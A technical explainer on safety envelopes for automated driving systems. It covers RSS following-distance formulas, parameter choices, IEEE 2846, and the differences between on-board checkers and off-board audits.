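# Safety envelopes as on-board and off-board checkers of automated driving systems

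## What a safety envelope is and where its checker can sit

A safety envelope is a margin of distance or time that an automated vehicle should keep between itself and other road users. Engineers compute it from quantities such as speed, reaction time and braking strength. A checker compares the vehicle's planned or actual driving with this margin. The checker can run on board, where it can trigger the brakes, or off board, where an auditor or regulator can use it to measure how the vehicle drives.

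An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver, within stated conditions called its operational design domain (ODD). In *Workshop Report*, an account of a meeting at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Greer, Griffor and Wollman (2019) list road types, speed range, lighting and weather among these conditions, and note that the developer specifies them. For example, a system built for dry city streets is not guaranteed to work on a snowy motorway.

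In the ADS, cameras, radar and other sensors gather raw signals. Perception software turns these into a model of the surroundings, which might include a car 40 metres ahead moving at 12 metres per second. Planning software then chooses a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point, and control software converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands. An error at any of these stages can cause a crash. An envelope test mainly checks planning, because it takes the surroundings as given and tests whether the vehicle has left enough room.

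Suppose two cars are travelling in one lane at 100 km/h, and the checker examines the driving of the rear car, called the ego vehicle. Slides for the NIST meeting by Weast, an executive of Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye (*An Open, Transparent, technology neutral Industry-driven Approach to Safety*), give stopping distances from that speed of 30.7 metres for a 2018 Porsche 911 GT3 and 43.9 metres for a 1996 Honda Civic. Suppose the Porsche is in front and the ego vehicle brakes like the Civic after a one-second reaction, during which it travels another 28 metres. If the Porsche brakes as hard as it can, the ego vehicle needs a gap of 28 + 43.9 − 30.7, or about 41 metres, to avoid hitting it. That gap is the safety envelope ahead of the ego vehicle at that moment. A measured gap of 35 metres violates the envelope, even though the Porsche will very probably not brake and nothing will happen.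 If the two cars are swapped, the required gap falls to about 15 metres.

The boundary has to lie well before the point of contact. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. They therefore distinguish the states in which no harm has happened yet from the smaller set of states in which the controller can still prevent harm permanently. A safety envelope is an attempt to mark the boundary of that smaller set. Engineers can also express this boundary in time. Ben Simpson, a safety researcher at the British transport research company TRL, counts time-to-collision among the envelope measures. This is the time until two vehicles collide if neither changes speed or direction.

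### Why engineers want a checker

Engineers normally verify safety software by tracing each requirement through the design to a test, but machine learning breaks this trace. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, 2017) points out that developers usually know what a trained component will do with inputs it has already seen, but generally have to test other inputs to find out. Greer and colleagues report that participants in the NIST meeting had a related worry about maintenance. Developers typically correct a neural network by training it on new data, which may spoil behaviour that had passed earlier tests. ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electronic safety, does not solve these problems. It deals with hardware failures and software bugs, and a vehicle free of both can still make a dangerous decision.

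One alternative is to let the vehicle drive and count the crashes. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, estimated how far it would have to drive. They put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving. At 30 miles per hour, an ADS would need more than 30 million miles to show it is no worse, and 30 billion to show the thousandfold improvement they expected society to demand. Even a clean record over that distance would not be conclusive, because they showed that a system that fails on average once in *N* hours has at least a 13.5 percent chance of completing *N* hours without a failure. For rare failures, the chance is close to 37 percent. They also argued that any change to the planning software restarts the count.

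Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016) reached a similar conclusion. The required distance was hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, which would have taken the test fleets of the time decades or centuries to drive. Fleets have since grown, and the robotaxi company Waymo has passed 200 million driverless miles, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). That is nearly seven times the 30 million miles in the calculation above, but less than one percent of the 30 billion. Mileage on this scale can support comparisons of the more common kinds of crash for one mature fleet, but it does not help a newcomer with a few hundred cars or anyone who wants to assess last month's software release.

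A checker partly eases both problems. Envelope violations happen far more often than crashes, so they yield data sooner, though Simpson cautions that nobody has yet gathered enough data from automated vehicles to establish how early signs like these relate to collisions. Hobbs and colleagues argue that a safety mechanism is generally easier to verify than the controller it guards, because it does not have to weigh comfort, progress or other driving goals. Verifying the mechanism does not become harder as the controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat the work whenever the controller changes. Hobbs and colleagues also caution that the mechanism is meant to raise confidence in a system, and that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller itself.

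### From aircraft to cars

The idea came to road vehicles from aviation. An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. In the late 1980s the Airbus A320 became the first commercial aircraft with full envelope protection in its control software, which prevents the pilot from pulling the nose up past the stalling angle. Boeing instead let the crew of its 777 override the limits by pushing hard enough on the controls.

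A related system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, guards against flying into the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the system levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. But a component that can overrule the pilot, or an automated vehicle's planner, can also do harm by intervening at the wrong moment. In 2018 and 2019 a flight protection system called MCAS activated in error on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners and pushed them into dives from which the crews could not recover, killing 346 people.

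The computer scientist Lui Sha turned the protective idea into a general method for software. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains it with a sorting problem. A programmer has a fast sorting program too complicated to verify and a slow one known to be correct. The programmer runs the fast program, allows it only to rearrange the items, and checks in one quick pass whether the list is in order. If the answer is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

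A moving machine produces no finished list to inspect, so Simplex, Sha's design for control systems, checks the machine's state instead. The complex controller may act as long as the resulting state stays within the region where a simple, verified backup could still take over. Sha again cites the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the stability envelope of a simpler controller derived from the Boeing 747. Simplex is still a common starting point. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), for example, extends it to the perception software of autonomous systems.

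In April 2017 Koopman proposed safety envelopes for automated vehicles, arguing that it should be easier to check behaviour for safety than to build perfect autonomy. He suggested using them to find faults during development and to trigger failsafes in vehicles on the road. Four months later Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe distances and a proper response, usually braking, that the vehicle must make when it no longer has a safe distance. They wanted rules that would prevent all collisions if every road user followed them, while still letting a car make progress in traffic. They defined the rules without reference to how any particular ADS works.

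### One set of formulas, two uses

That neutrality allowed the promoters of RSS to present it both as a check on the vehicle's decisions and as a performance benchmark for regulators, as Weast did. Intel's fact sheet *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS)* describes a layer independent of the planner that rejects dangerous actions, and also recommends RSS as a starting point for deciding which vehicles deserve "a license to drive". Mobileye's *RSS Explained* (2019) proposes both uses too. The check inside the car seems to have come first, since Mobileye's *Vision Zero* (2019) states that RSS was originally "a safety seal for the decision making process".

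Intel and Mobileye also claimed that, because the model is mathematical and open to proof, testing need only confirm that an implementation matches it. This is right about the arithmetic, but it leaves out whether the distances fed into the formulas are accurate and whether the assumed braking and reaction times are sensible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves left the parameter values to discussion with regulators. Greer and colleagues listed other open questions, including whether anyone can write a complete set of RSS rules and whether a vehicle can reach the model's "safe state" in every ODD.

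The two jobs also have different requirements. A check on decisions must finish within a fraction of a second, using only what the car can perceive. A regulator can wait a week for the result but has reason to want data and settings that the manufacturer did not choose. The assessment can also be circular, because a car that plans by RSS will tend to score well on an RSS benchmark whether or not the RSS limits are correct.

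### Four placements

An envelope test can move between these jobs because it needs little information. *Operational Safety Assessment Methodology Framework* (Como, 2022) sorts driving metrics by the access they require. "Black box" metrics need nothing from inside the ADS, "grey box" metrics need its status messages, "white box" metrics need its processed data, such as perception output, and "clear box" metrics need its raw data. Safety envelope metrics are black-box metrics because anyone who knows the vehicles' positions and speeds can compute them, given assumptions about braking and reaction.

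The checker can be placed in four ways, which differ in whether the check runs in time to intervene, whose data it uses, and who controls it. Control here covers both which software can ignore the result and which organisation sets the parameters.

| Placement | In time to intervene? | Data | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-planner check | Yes | The ADS's own perception | The planner itself, written by the developer |
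| Separate on-board checker | Yes | Usually the ADS's perception, sometimes other sensors | An isolated component, usually from the same developer |
| Log-based audit | No | What the vehicle recorded | Whoever holds the logs: developer, auditor or regulator |
| Outside measurement | No | Sensors that do not belong to the ADS | Whoever runs the sensors |

An in-planner check is a step in the planning software, such as one that discards every candidate trajectory that would bring the ego vehicle too close to the car ahead. A separate on-board checker receives the planner's finished trajectory and can overrule it. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes such a checker, a separate validation layer that verifies the trajectories Waymo's generative model produces. Waymo (2026) adds that this layer is itself AI-based. This differs from Simplex, whose guard is simple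 enough to verify.

SAE International's *Dynamic Driving Task Assessment (DA) Metrics for Automated Driving Systems* (2025), a recommended practice from the engineering standards body, envisages off-board monitoring, in which a third party collects measurements over many trips to track how an ADS drives. If the measurements come from the vehicle's records, this is a log-based audit. To measure from outside the vehicle, the evaluator needs separate sensors. Jammula, Wishart and Yang (2022), in *Evaluation of Operational Safety Assessment (OSA) Metrics for Automated Vehicles*, located vehicles in video of real traffic, matched them to a map, and computed safety-envelope measures wherever one car was following another.

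### Verification and independence

Each placement makes some things easier to establish and others harder, and comparing them requires distinguishing verification from validation. Verification means showing that the checker meets its specification, which here means that it computes the 41 metres correctly and, on board, brakes in time when the gap is smaller. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with validation, which concerns whether engineers built the right system. A checker that always enforces a 41-metre gap passes verification even if wet roads require 70 metres.

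Independence is a looser word, and suppliers use it loosely. It has three senses here.

Independence of data means that the checker does not rely on the same observations as the ADS. The open-source RSS library in Weast's slides lacks this independence because it sits between planning and acting and uses a model of the surroundings that the ADS supplies. Intel calls RSS independent of the planner, but that claim does not cover the data. If perception misses a cyclist, the cyclist is missing from the checker's model too, so the checker does not stop the planner from driving at the cyclist. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats both the system and its checker. A log-based audit can have the same blind spot when the log holds only what the vehicle perceived.

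Independence of design means that the checker and the ADS do not share methods or code that could contain a mistake. Running two copies of the same program protects against a failed chip but not against a bug, since both copies contain it. *Synergistic Simplex* makes this point about learned components and gives it as a reason to use different algorithms or kinds of sensor. A learned checker trained on the same driving data as the planner might well make some of the same errors.

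A checker is organisationally independent when the people who set its parameters and read its results do not answer to the developer. Waymo builds both its planner and the layer that validates it, so any separation between them is technical. The real-world tests in Como's work used a roadside site run by an Arizona county's transport department. Such a public body can publish unwelcome results but cannot apply the vehicle's brakes.

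## Defining the envelope and choosing its numbers

The 41-metre gap behind the braking Porsche is the distance the ego vehicle travels before and during braking, minus the distance the Porsche travels while braking. The RSS formula has the same form, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also allow for the possibility that the ego vehicle is speeding up when the car ahead starts to brake, and keeps speeding up until it responds.

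### The following distance

Under RSS, a gap is safe if the ego vehicle would avoid a collision in the worst case that the assumptions allow. In that case the car ahead, or lead car, brakes at its hardest assumed rate until it stops. The ego vehicle accelerates throughout its response time, then brakes at a guaranteed minimum rate until it stops too. The required gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2c)

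or zero if the result is negative. The symbols have these meanings, with values for an example in which both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h):

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Speed of the ego vehicle | 20 m/s |
| u | Speed of the lead car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the ego vehicle | 0.5 s |
| a | Hardest acceleration of the ego vehicle during the response time | 2 m/s² |
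| b | Weakest braking of the ego vehicle after the response time | 4 or 6 m/s² |
| c | Hardest braking of the lead car | 8 m/s² |

During the response time the ego vehicle covers vρ, or 10 metres, plus ½aρ², or 0.25 metres, because it is accelerating. At the end of that time it is travelling at v + aρ, or 21 m/s. The stopping distance of a car that brakes steadily is its speed squared divided by twice its braking rate, so at 4 m/s² the ego vehicle needs another 55.1 metres. The lead car, braking at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s, stops in 25 metres. The envelope is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or 40.4 metres. If the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² instead, its braking distance falls to 36.75 metres and the envelope shrinks to 22.0 metres.

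A measured gap of 30 metres is therefore a violation if engineers assume braking at 4 m/s² and acceptable if they assume 6 m/s². If they assume 6 but wet tyres allow only 4, the checker accepts the gap. If the lead car then brakes at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle hits it at about 9 m/s (33 km/h) after the lead car has stopped. If they assume 4 but the car can manage 6, the checker flags a gap that the car could have handled, and an on-board checker makes a false intervention.

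The lead car's braking rate, c, is harder to settle, because the quality of another car's brakes is unknown. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a high value will rarely turn out to be too low, but it makes the ego vehicle very defensive. An infinite value would mean assuming that every car ahead is standing still, and would increase the 22.0 metres in the example to 47. They left the values to regulators, and these could differ between human and robotic drivers and between dry, wet and icy roads. For comparison, the two-second rule, which Mobileye mentions as a rule of thumb for human drivers, gives 40 metres at this speed, whatever the state of the brakes.

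For two cars approaching head-on, RSS adds the two stopping distances instead of subtracting one from the other. The car on the wrong side of the road has to brake harder. If the cars in the example were each travelling at 20 m/s, with the wrong-way car braking at 6 m/s² and the other at 4 m/s², they would need about 112 metres between them.

### Sideways distance and the proper response

On a road with several lanes, a car can be only two metres away and pose no danger if it stays in the next lane. RSS therefore has a second, lateral distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measure it in coordinates that follow the lane, so that a car going round a bend does not count as moving sideways.

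The lateral calculation assumes that both cars accelerate towards each other during the response time ρ, then brake sideways until neither is moving across the road. Each car moves sideways by wρ + ½kρ² + (w + kρ)²/(2q), where w is its sideways speed towards the other car, k is its sideways acceleration and q is its sideways braking. The required distance is the sum for both cars plus a small margin. Cars always wobble a little, so a car's sideways speed counts as zero if the car returns to its starting position before leaving a narrow band.

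These parameters matter as much as the braking rates do. For example, two cars with no sideways speed need 0.8 metres between them if the response time is half a second, and 2.3 metres if it is one second, assuming a margin of 0.3 metres and 1 m/s² for both sideways acceleration and sideways braking. Cars 1.9 metres wide, each centred in a lane 3.5 metres wide, are only 1.6 metres apart, so the one-second setting would classify ordinary side-by-side driving as too close.

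A situation is dangerous only when the longitudinal and lateral distances are both too short. A car ahead in the same lane is always too close laterally, but this does not matter as long as it is far enough ahead. Similarly, a car alongside can stay too close longitudinally if it keeps to its own lane.

The proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If the ego vehicle was following another car and came too close, it must limit its acceleration during the response time and then brake at rate b or harder until it has restored the gap or stopped. The lead car must not brake harder than c. If the two cars were side by side and one drifted across, both must stop any sideways movement towards each other. A car that cuts in from the next lane must therefore abandon the manoeuvre, and the car behind it at first need only stay in its lane.

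A snapshot may not be enough to apply the rules. Two cars 15 metres apart in one lane might be that close because the rear car closed up or because the front car cut in, and the duties differ in the two cases. Anyone checking the situation afterwards needs data from before it became dangerous.

If the other driver does not respond properly, RSS also requires the ego vehicle to brake or steer out of the way when it can do so without causing another collision. To find such a manoeuvre, the software assumes that the other car will keep its current acceleration or, if it is braking, keep braking until it stops. This requirement is part of the last of the five informal rules behind RSS. The others are to avoid hitting anyone from behind, not to cut in recklessly, to yield when someone else wrongly takes the right of way, and to take care where visibility is poor.

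Because the rules never require a car to speed up, the software can handle each neighbouring car separately and then obey the strictest limit on its own acceleration. If a car had to accelerate away from someone approaching fast from behind, that duty could conflict with braking for the car in front, and the software would have to solve for all the vehicles at once. The simple structure also helps with proofs, including the machine-checked proof for the longitudinal rules in *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023).

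### When the ego vehicle has the better brakes

The following-distance formula compares where the two cars come to rest. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) showed that this comparison can miss a collision that happens before the cars stop. The analysis was part of a joint project to test and improve RSS, with funding from Intel, where Weast worked.

Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², while the lead car travels at 28 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s². The response time is 0.5 seconds, and the ego vehicle does not accelerate during it. The ego vehicle covers 15 metres during the response time and 56.25 metres while braking, so it needs 71.25 metres to stop. The lead car needs 78.4 metres. Since the ego vehicle stops in the shorter distance, the formula gives a required gap of zero.

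But the ego vehicle is faster at first. During the response time it gains 1.6 metres on the lead car, which has already begun to brake. At the end of that half-second, the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s and the lead car at 25.5 m/s. The ego vehicle then brakes 3 m/s² harder than the lead car, so it takes another 1.5 seconds to match the lead car's speed and gains a further 3.4 metres in that time. The cars collide unless the initial gap is at least 5.0 metres. The difference in speed at impact would be at most 4.5 m/s, but even a light impact can be dangerous at motorway speed.

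The original proof does not cover this case, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that the ego vehicle brakes less hard than the lead car. Yet they also suggest a higher braking value for robotic cars, which makes exceptions more likely, as does following a heavy lorry. The correction is to calculate how much the gap shrinks until the two speeds match, and to use that figure if it is larger than the one from the original formula. It applies when the ego vehicle has the stronger brakes and is still faster than the lead car after the response time. Without the correction, a checker that implements the published formula correctly would accept a one-metre gap here.

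### Friction, slopes and uncertainty

The braking rates, treated so far as fixed numbers, depend on the road. Friction limits how hard the tyres can push against the road, and on a downhill slope gravity works against the brakes. For a car using all the available grip, the braking rate is g(f cos θ − sin θ), where g is 9.8 m/s², f is the coefficient of friction and θ is the angle of the downhill slope. With a coefficient of 0.8, this is 7.8 m/s² on a level road and about 6.8 m/s² on a 10 percent descent. On ice with a coefficient of 0.1, the car cannot slow down at all on the same descent, so no following distance is long enough.

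Cornering also uses grip. A car taking a curve with a 100-metre radius at 20 m/s needs 4 m/s² of sideways acceleration. If its tyres can provide 7.8 m/s² in total, about 6.7 m/s² remains for braking, because the two forces act at right angles.

Koopman and colleagues list many reasons the ego vehicle might brake worse than expected, such as hot brakes, a splash from a puddle, cold tyres or worn tread. The lead car might brake better than expected because its owner fitted better tyres. Most cars cannot brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but some can. Two cars on the same stretch of road may also have different grip. In snow, for example, the lead car might brake on a cleared wheel track while the ego vehicle, slightly to one side, slides on ice.

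Assuming the worst about everything would require absurdly long following distances. Koopman and colleagues imagine a steep, icy valley in which the lead car slides down one side, up the other and back down into the ego vehicle. Allowing for that might mean leaving a kilometre between cars even on a warm summer day. They also decided against putting probability distributions into the formula, because this would lose much of the benefit of a provable rule. They didn't want to pick a "worst" value that is only probably the worst either, because they think this hides the problem.

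One proposal is to divide the ODD into many small regions, called micro-ODDs. One might cover speeds of 54 to 56 miles per hour on a flat, dry, divided highway, and another every icy hill. Each region has its own limits on friction, braking and other conditions, and engineers calculate the envelope for the worst case within those limits. They can also test that worst case physically. In one example, with both cars at 25 m/s, an ego vehicle on ice behind a car on a good surface needs a following distance of more than half a kilometre. By the same formula, an ego vehicle that can brake at 0.6 g behind a car braking at 1 g needs about 40 metres.

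The only remaining uncertainty is whether the vehicle is using the right region. To decide, the software would combine sensor data with prior expectations. If a ball rolls into the street, for instance, the software should expect a child and slow the vehicle sharply. Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics of switching between regions to future work.

Switching between regions is probably the hardest part. If a car following at a comfortable 40 metres suddenly enters the icy region, where it needs 500 metres, it violates the envelope immediately, when its brakes are least effective. Koopman and colleagues suggest switching early, for example by slowing down before a bridge in near-freezing weather. That requires a good forecast or friction estimate, and the source of that information becomes part of the trusted base, the set of parts that must work correctly for the safety claim to hold.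 They point out that even a local weather service becomes safety-critical once a vehicle relies on it for this.

### What IEEE 2846 fixes and leaves open

Koopman and colleagues recommended taking the question of how to balance safety and usefulness to governments and standards bodies. One such body, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), published a standard on these assumptions, IEEE 2846, in April 2022, and that edition is still active. IEEE's page for the standard (2022) lists one amendment, 2846a-2025, which adds lane-change scenarios and more types of road user. According to IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026), the approved draft of the amendment was already on sale, and a formal reissue was due that summer.

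The standard concerns what it calls safety-related models. In slides on the nearly final draft, IEEE (2022) defines these as representations of safe driving based on assumptions about what other road users might reasonably do. A note to the definition lists motion planning and both on-board and off-board checkers as examples, so in principle the standard applies to both kinds of checker.

The standard specifies which assumptions a model must consider in each of a set of common scenarios. When the ego vehicle follows another road user, the model must consider an upper limit on that road user's braking. When it drives beside another road user, the model must consider limits on that road user's sideways speed, sideways acceleration and response time. Other scenarios include oncoming traffic, people crossing the road, and junctions where a building or a parked bus blocks the view.

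The slides give these limits as symbols without values. Two developers could therefore both consider the lead car's braking, but one could assume a maximum of 6 m/s² and the other 10 m/s². In the 20 m/s example, with the ego vehicle braking at 6 m/s², their envelopes would be 13.7 and 27.0 metres. The standard also covers only assumptions about other road users, so its minimum list doesn't include the ego vehicle's own braking, although raising that value from 4 to 6 m/s² shortened the envelope from 40.4 to 22.0 metres.

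An event is "reasonably foreseeable" if it is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence", which does not narrow the choice of numbers much. A companion review of 30 technical documents shows how widely pedestrian speeds can range. At crossings, studies found average walking speeds between 1.5 and 1.93 m/s, but the maximum for people crossing illegally was 4.6 m/s in one source and 12.4 m/s in others, about the top speed of a world-record sprinter. Someone standing five metres from the vehicle's path would reach it in 3.3 seconds at 1.5 m/s, 1.1 seconds at 4.6 m/s and 0.4 seconds at 12.4 m/s.

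IEEE (2024) addressed the missing values in a separate recommended practice, IEEE 3321, which covers ways to find values, update them as a scenario unfolds and validate the choice. The user still has to choose the values. According to IEEE's *WG*, the working group's web page, IEEE 2846 does not cover perception and prediction errors or guarantee the safety of the overall system. These limits make it hard to accept the slides' claim that only IEEE 2846 provides a framework for acceptable risk.

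Companies that build automated vehicles or supply parts for them strongly influence the standard. In May 2026 the working group had eight active voting members, including Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia. Regulators occasionally attended as observers. Neither Intel nor Mobileye was on the voting list.

Some regulators have set numbers themselves. German rules allow a developer to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². In the example, this would lengthen the envelope to 45.4 metres if the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s², or to 27.0 metres if it brakes at 6 m/s². The UN regulation on automated lane keeping sets a formula for cut-ins, as Ciuffo, Mattas and Galassi (2020) explain in *Safety assurance of automated driving systems*. Once the other car is 30 centimetres inside the lane, the ADS must avoid a collision if the time-to-collision exceeds the closing speed divided by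 12, plus 0.35 seconds. The 12 is twice an assumed braking rate of 6 m/s², and the 0.35 seconds is a response time. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is about 1.2 seconds.

### Other ways to compute the boundary

RSS reduces the problem to two distances and a few parameters, while other envelopes start from the paths the vehicles could take. Nvidia's Safety Force Field, which *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) describes, begins with a set of safe control policies for each road user. Each policy must bring that road user to a full stop in finite time. The software computes every trajectory these policies could produce, including the vehicle's shape and a safety margin at each point. The result is the vehicle's claimed set, roughly the space it might need to stop.

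Two road users are in danger when their claimed sets can collide. A function called the safety potential rates their combined state. It must never rise while both follow their safe policies, so a vehicle that detects a rise can infer that at least one of them is not following its policy. One such function uses the time at which the two would meet and the time each needs to stop. Because the method considers whole trajectories, it should detect the mid-braking collision that the original RSS formula misses, but it still needs assumptions about how hard each vehicle can brake.

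Reachable-set methods take a more general approach. Given limits on steering, acceleration and braking, they compute every state a vehicle could reach. A car at 20 m/s that can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brake at up to 8 m/s² will be between 16 and 21 metres further on after one second, and between 24 and 44 metres after two. A planned path is safe for those two seconds if it avoids everywhere other road users could be at each moment. These reachable regions grow quickly, though, and in dense traffic the ego vehicle may soon have no path that avoids them.

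Another version works backwards from the collision. It treats driving as a game in which one player tries to cause a crash and the other tries to avoid it, and it finds the states from which the second player can no longer be sure of escaping. *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (2021) cites a 2005 formulation by Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, which uses a Hamilton-Jacobi equation. The resulting boundary comes close to the one Hobbs and colleagues described with their example of a car heading for a wall. The computation grows very quickly with the number of quantities that describe the situation, so engineers usually simplify the vehicle models or compute these sets of states in advance.

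The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has worked on a related measure. NHTSA (2020) describes an early version from 2017 that calculated the physically possible trajectories of all nearby road users over a short period and counted how many combinations ended in a crash. This took too much computing power. Its successor, the Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric (MPrISM), evaluates only the ego vehicle's best response to the worst choices others could make, and can run on live data at a reasonable speed.

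MPrISM thus makes more optimistic assumptions than RSS about the ego vehicle and more pessimistic ones about everyone else. RSS assumes only that the ego vehicle can achieve its guaranteed minimum braking, whereas MPrISM allows for everything the vehicle could do. When one car follows another, the lead car's worst choice is to brake hard, so the two approaches should give similar results for similar braking limits. They differ more on a busy motorway, where the car in the next lane could swerve into the ego vehicle at any moment. MPrISM accounts for that possibility, while RSS makes the other car responsible for keeping to its lane. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend this on the grounds that a car surrounded by traffic can never be absolutely safe from its neighbours, so a rule requiring absolute safety would prevent it from driving in traffic.

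All of these methods can produce a sharp boundary, where a few centimetres separate a safe gap from a violation. The fuzzy model of Ciuffo, Mattas and Galassi at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre avoids this by using two distances. Above the longer one, which assumes that the ego vehicle brakes comfortably, the gap is fully safe. Below the shorter one, which assumes hard braking, it is fully unsafe. In between, the model gives a degree of danger from 0 to 1, so the vehicle can brake gently before it needs to brake hard. If 4 m/s² counts as comfortable and 6 m/s² as hard, the two distances in the RSS example are 40.4 and 22.0 metres, and a 30-metre gap scores about 0.57. A graded score suits a car that should slow down smoothly, but an auditor who reports violations must still decide what score counts as one.

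### Different numbers for a checker and an auditor

Ciuffo and colleagues considered two ways an authority could use an envelope. The first is to require every ADS to maintain the envelope at all times. This would be transparent and follow from physics, but it would restrict how manufacturers design driving behaviour, and fixed values might hold back innovation. The second, which they preferred, is to use the envelope to decide which crashes an ADS should be able to prevent, and so which crashes a test may fairly include.

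In one set of cut-in simulations, the braking rate in the RSS formula was 6 m/s², but the simulated car could brake at up to 7.6 m/s². An assessor can reasonably allow this difference, because the formula sets a common standard that the car may exceed. The opposite difference would be dangerous in an on-board checker, because if the formula uses 6 m/s² and the car can manage only 4 m/s², the checker will brake too late.

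The RSS formula assumes that the car brakes at full strength as soon as the response time, ρ, is over. In the simulations of Ciuffo and colleagues, braking strength could grow by only 12.65 m/s² each second, so the car took 0.6 seconds to reach its maximum. At 20 m/s this delay adds about 6 metres to the stopping distance. The engineers of an on-board checker can measure the delay in their own car and include it in ρ, along with sensor and software delays. An auditor comparing several makes of car may not know these figures and would probably have to use one value for all of them.

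Measurement error shifts the thresholds for on-board and off-board checkers in opposite directions. Suppose the envelope requires a gap of at least 22 metres and the measured gap may be wrong by up to one metre. An on-board checker that must not miss a violation has to act when the measured gap falls below 23 metres. An off-board auditor who wants to be certain before accusing a developer should count only measured gaps below 21 metres.

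False alarms also have different consequences, since one on board may cause hard braking on a motorway with a lorry close behind, while one in an audit takes up an analyst's time on a harmless event. An auditor looking for early signs of trouble can therefore use a longer envelope than the one that triggers the brakes, and will collect more data that way.

Finally, an audit that uses the developer's own values is circular. Suppose a developer assumes braking at 6 m/s² and its cars regularly follow at 30 metres in the conditions of the example. The audit finds no violation in those gaps, because the developer's value requires only 22.0 metres. If the auditor assumes 4 m/s² instead, every one of those gaps is more than 10 metres too short. The auditor then has reason to ask the developer for evidence that its cars can brake at 6 m/s² on the roads where they drive, including in the rain.

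## Building an on-board checker

An on-board checker has to finish its calculation before the car has travelled more than a few metres, and then act on the result.

### One control cycle

In *Real-time safety assessment of trajectories for autonomous driving* (2021), Dinh, Romano and colleagues describe a checker they built at the company IVEX. In each cycle, the checker receives a list of nearby objects from the perception software and one or more trajectories from the planner. Each trajectory might cover the next five seconds.

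The data must be recent. At 20 m/s the car covers six metres in 0.3 seconds, so a 0.3-second-old measurement of the distance to a parked car ahead is six metres too long. For this reason, *Safe and Protected* (Hoffmann, Fröhlich and colleagues, 2026) attaches an expiry time to each item of data. Its checker reads messages on the vehicle's internal network and tests whether each component used data that was still valid.

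For each point on the trajectory, the IVEX checker calculates where other road users could be by then in the worst case its assumptions allow. It then selects the applicable rules from RSS and IVEX's own additions, and calculates the limits they place on the car's motion. Finally, it lists the points that break a limit.

Suppose the ego vehicle and the car ahead are travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres apart, and the planner proposes to speed up by 1 m/s over the next second. With the RSS values from the earlier example and the ego vehicle braking at 6 m/s², the envelope is 22.0 metres, so the first point passes. For the point one second ahead, the checker assumes that the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² throughout that second. The lead car would then be travelling at 12 m/s and the ego vehicle at 21 m/s. The gap would be 25.5 metres and the envelope 42.1 metres, so that point fails.

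A possible violation several seconds away is no reason to brake while the lead car has not braked. If the lead car does brake, the next check comes a fraction of a second later, which leaves time for the proper response. A checker that braked for every violation that could happen within five seconds would make it almost impossible to follow another car. Dinh and colleagues treat a distant violation as a reason for caution and require action only when the violation is near.

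In one simulation, a car overtook the ego vehicle on the right and cut in. At 4.1 seconds, the checker found a possible violation 2.5 seconds ahead, which required no action. At 9.3 seconds, as the other car was cutting in, the checker reported a violation because the ego vehicle was not braking at the required 3.64 m/s² or harder. By 10.0 seconds, the required braking had risen to 5.08 m/s². The ego vehicle still did not brake, because in this experiment the checker only sent its results to a screen. The cars avoided a crash only because the other car sped up.

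In a complete vehicle, the results would go to a risk analyser, which weighs the candidate trajectories, and then to a decider, which passes one of them to the control software. If no candidate is safe enough, the decider picks an emergency manoeuvre from a stored library. This checker can therefore approve or replace a plan, while some other checkers can also modify it.

### How fast the IVEX checker runs

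Dinh and colleagues ran the checker on one core of an Infineon Aurix TC397, a microcontroller for safety-critical functions in cars. They used 24 simulated scenarios modelled on the tests of Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme. The scenarios all took place on a straight four-lane road and included cut-ins, sudden stops and a traffic jam with 30 other cars. The simulator sent new data every 100 milliseconds.

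With 30 cars nearby, the checker took about 15 milliseconds for a one-second trajectory, about 20 for a two-second trajectory and less than 40 for a five-second one. The time grew in proportion to the number of cars. With five cars nearby, it checked ten trajectories in less than 40 milliseconds.

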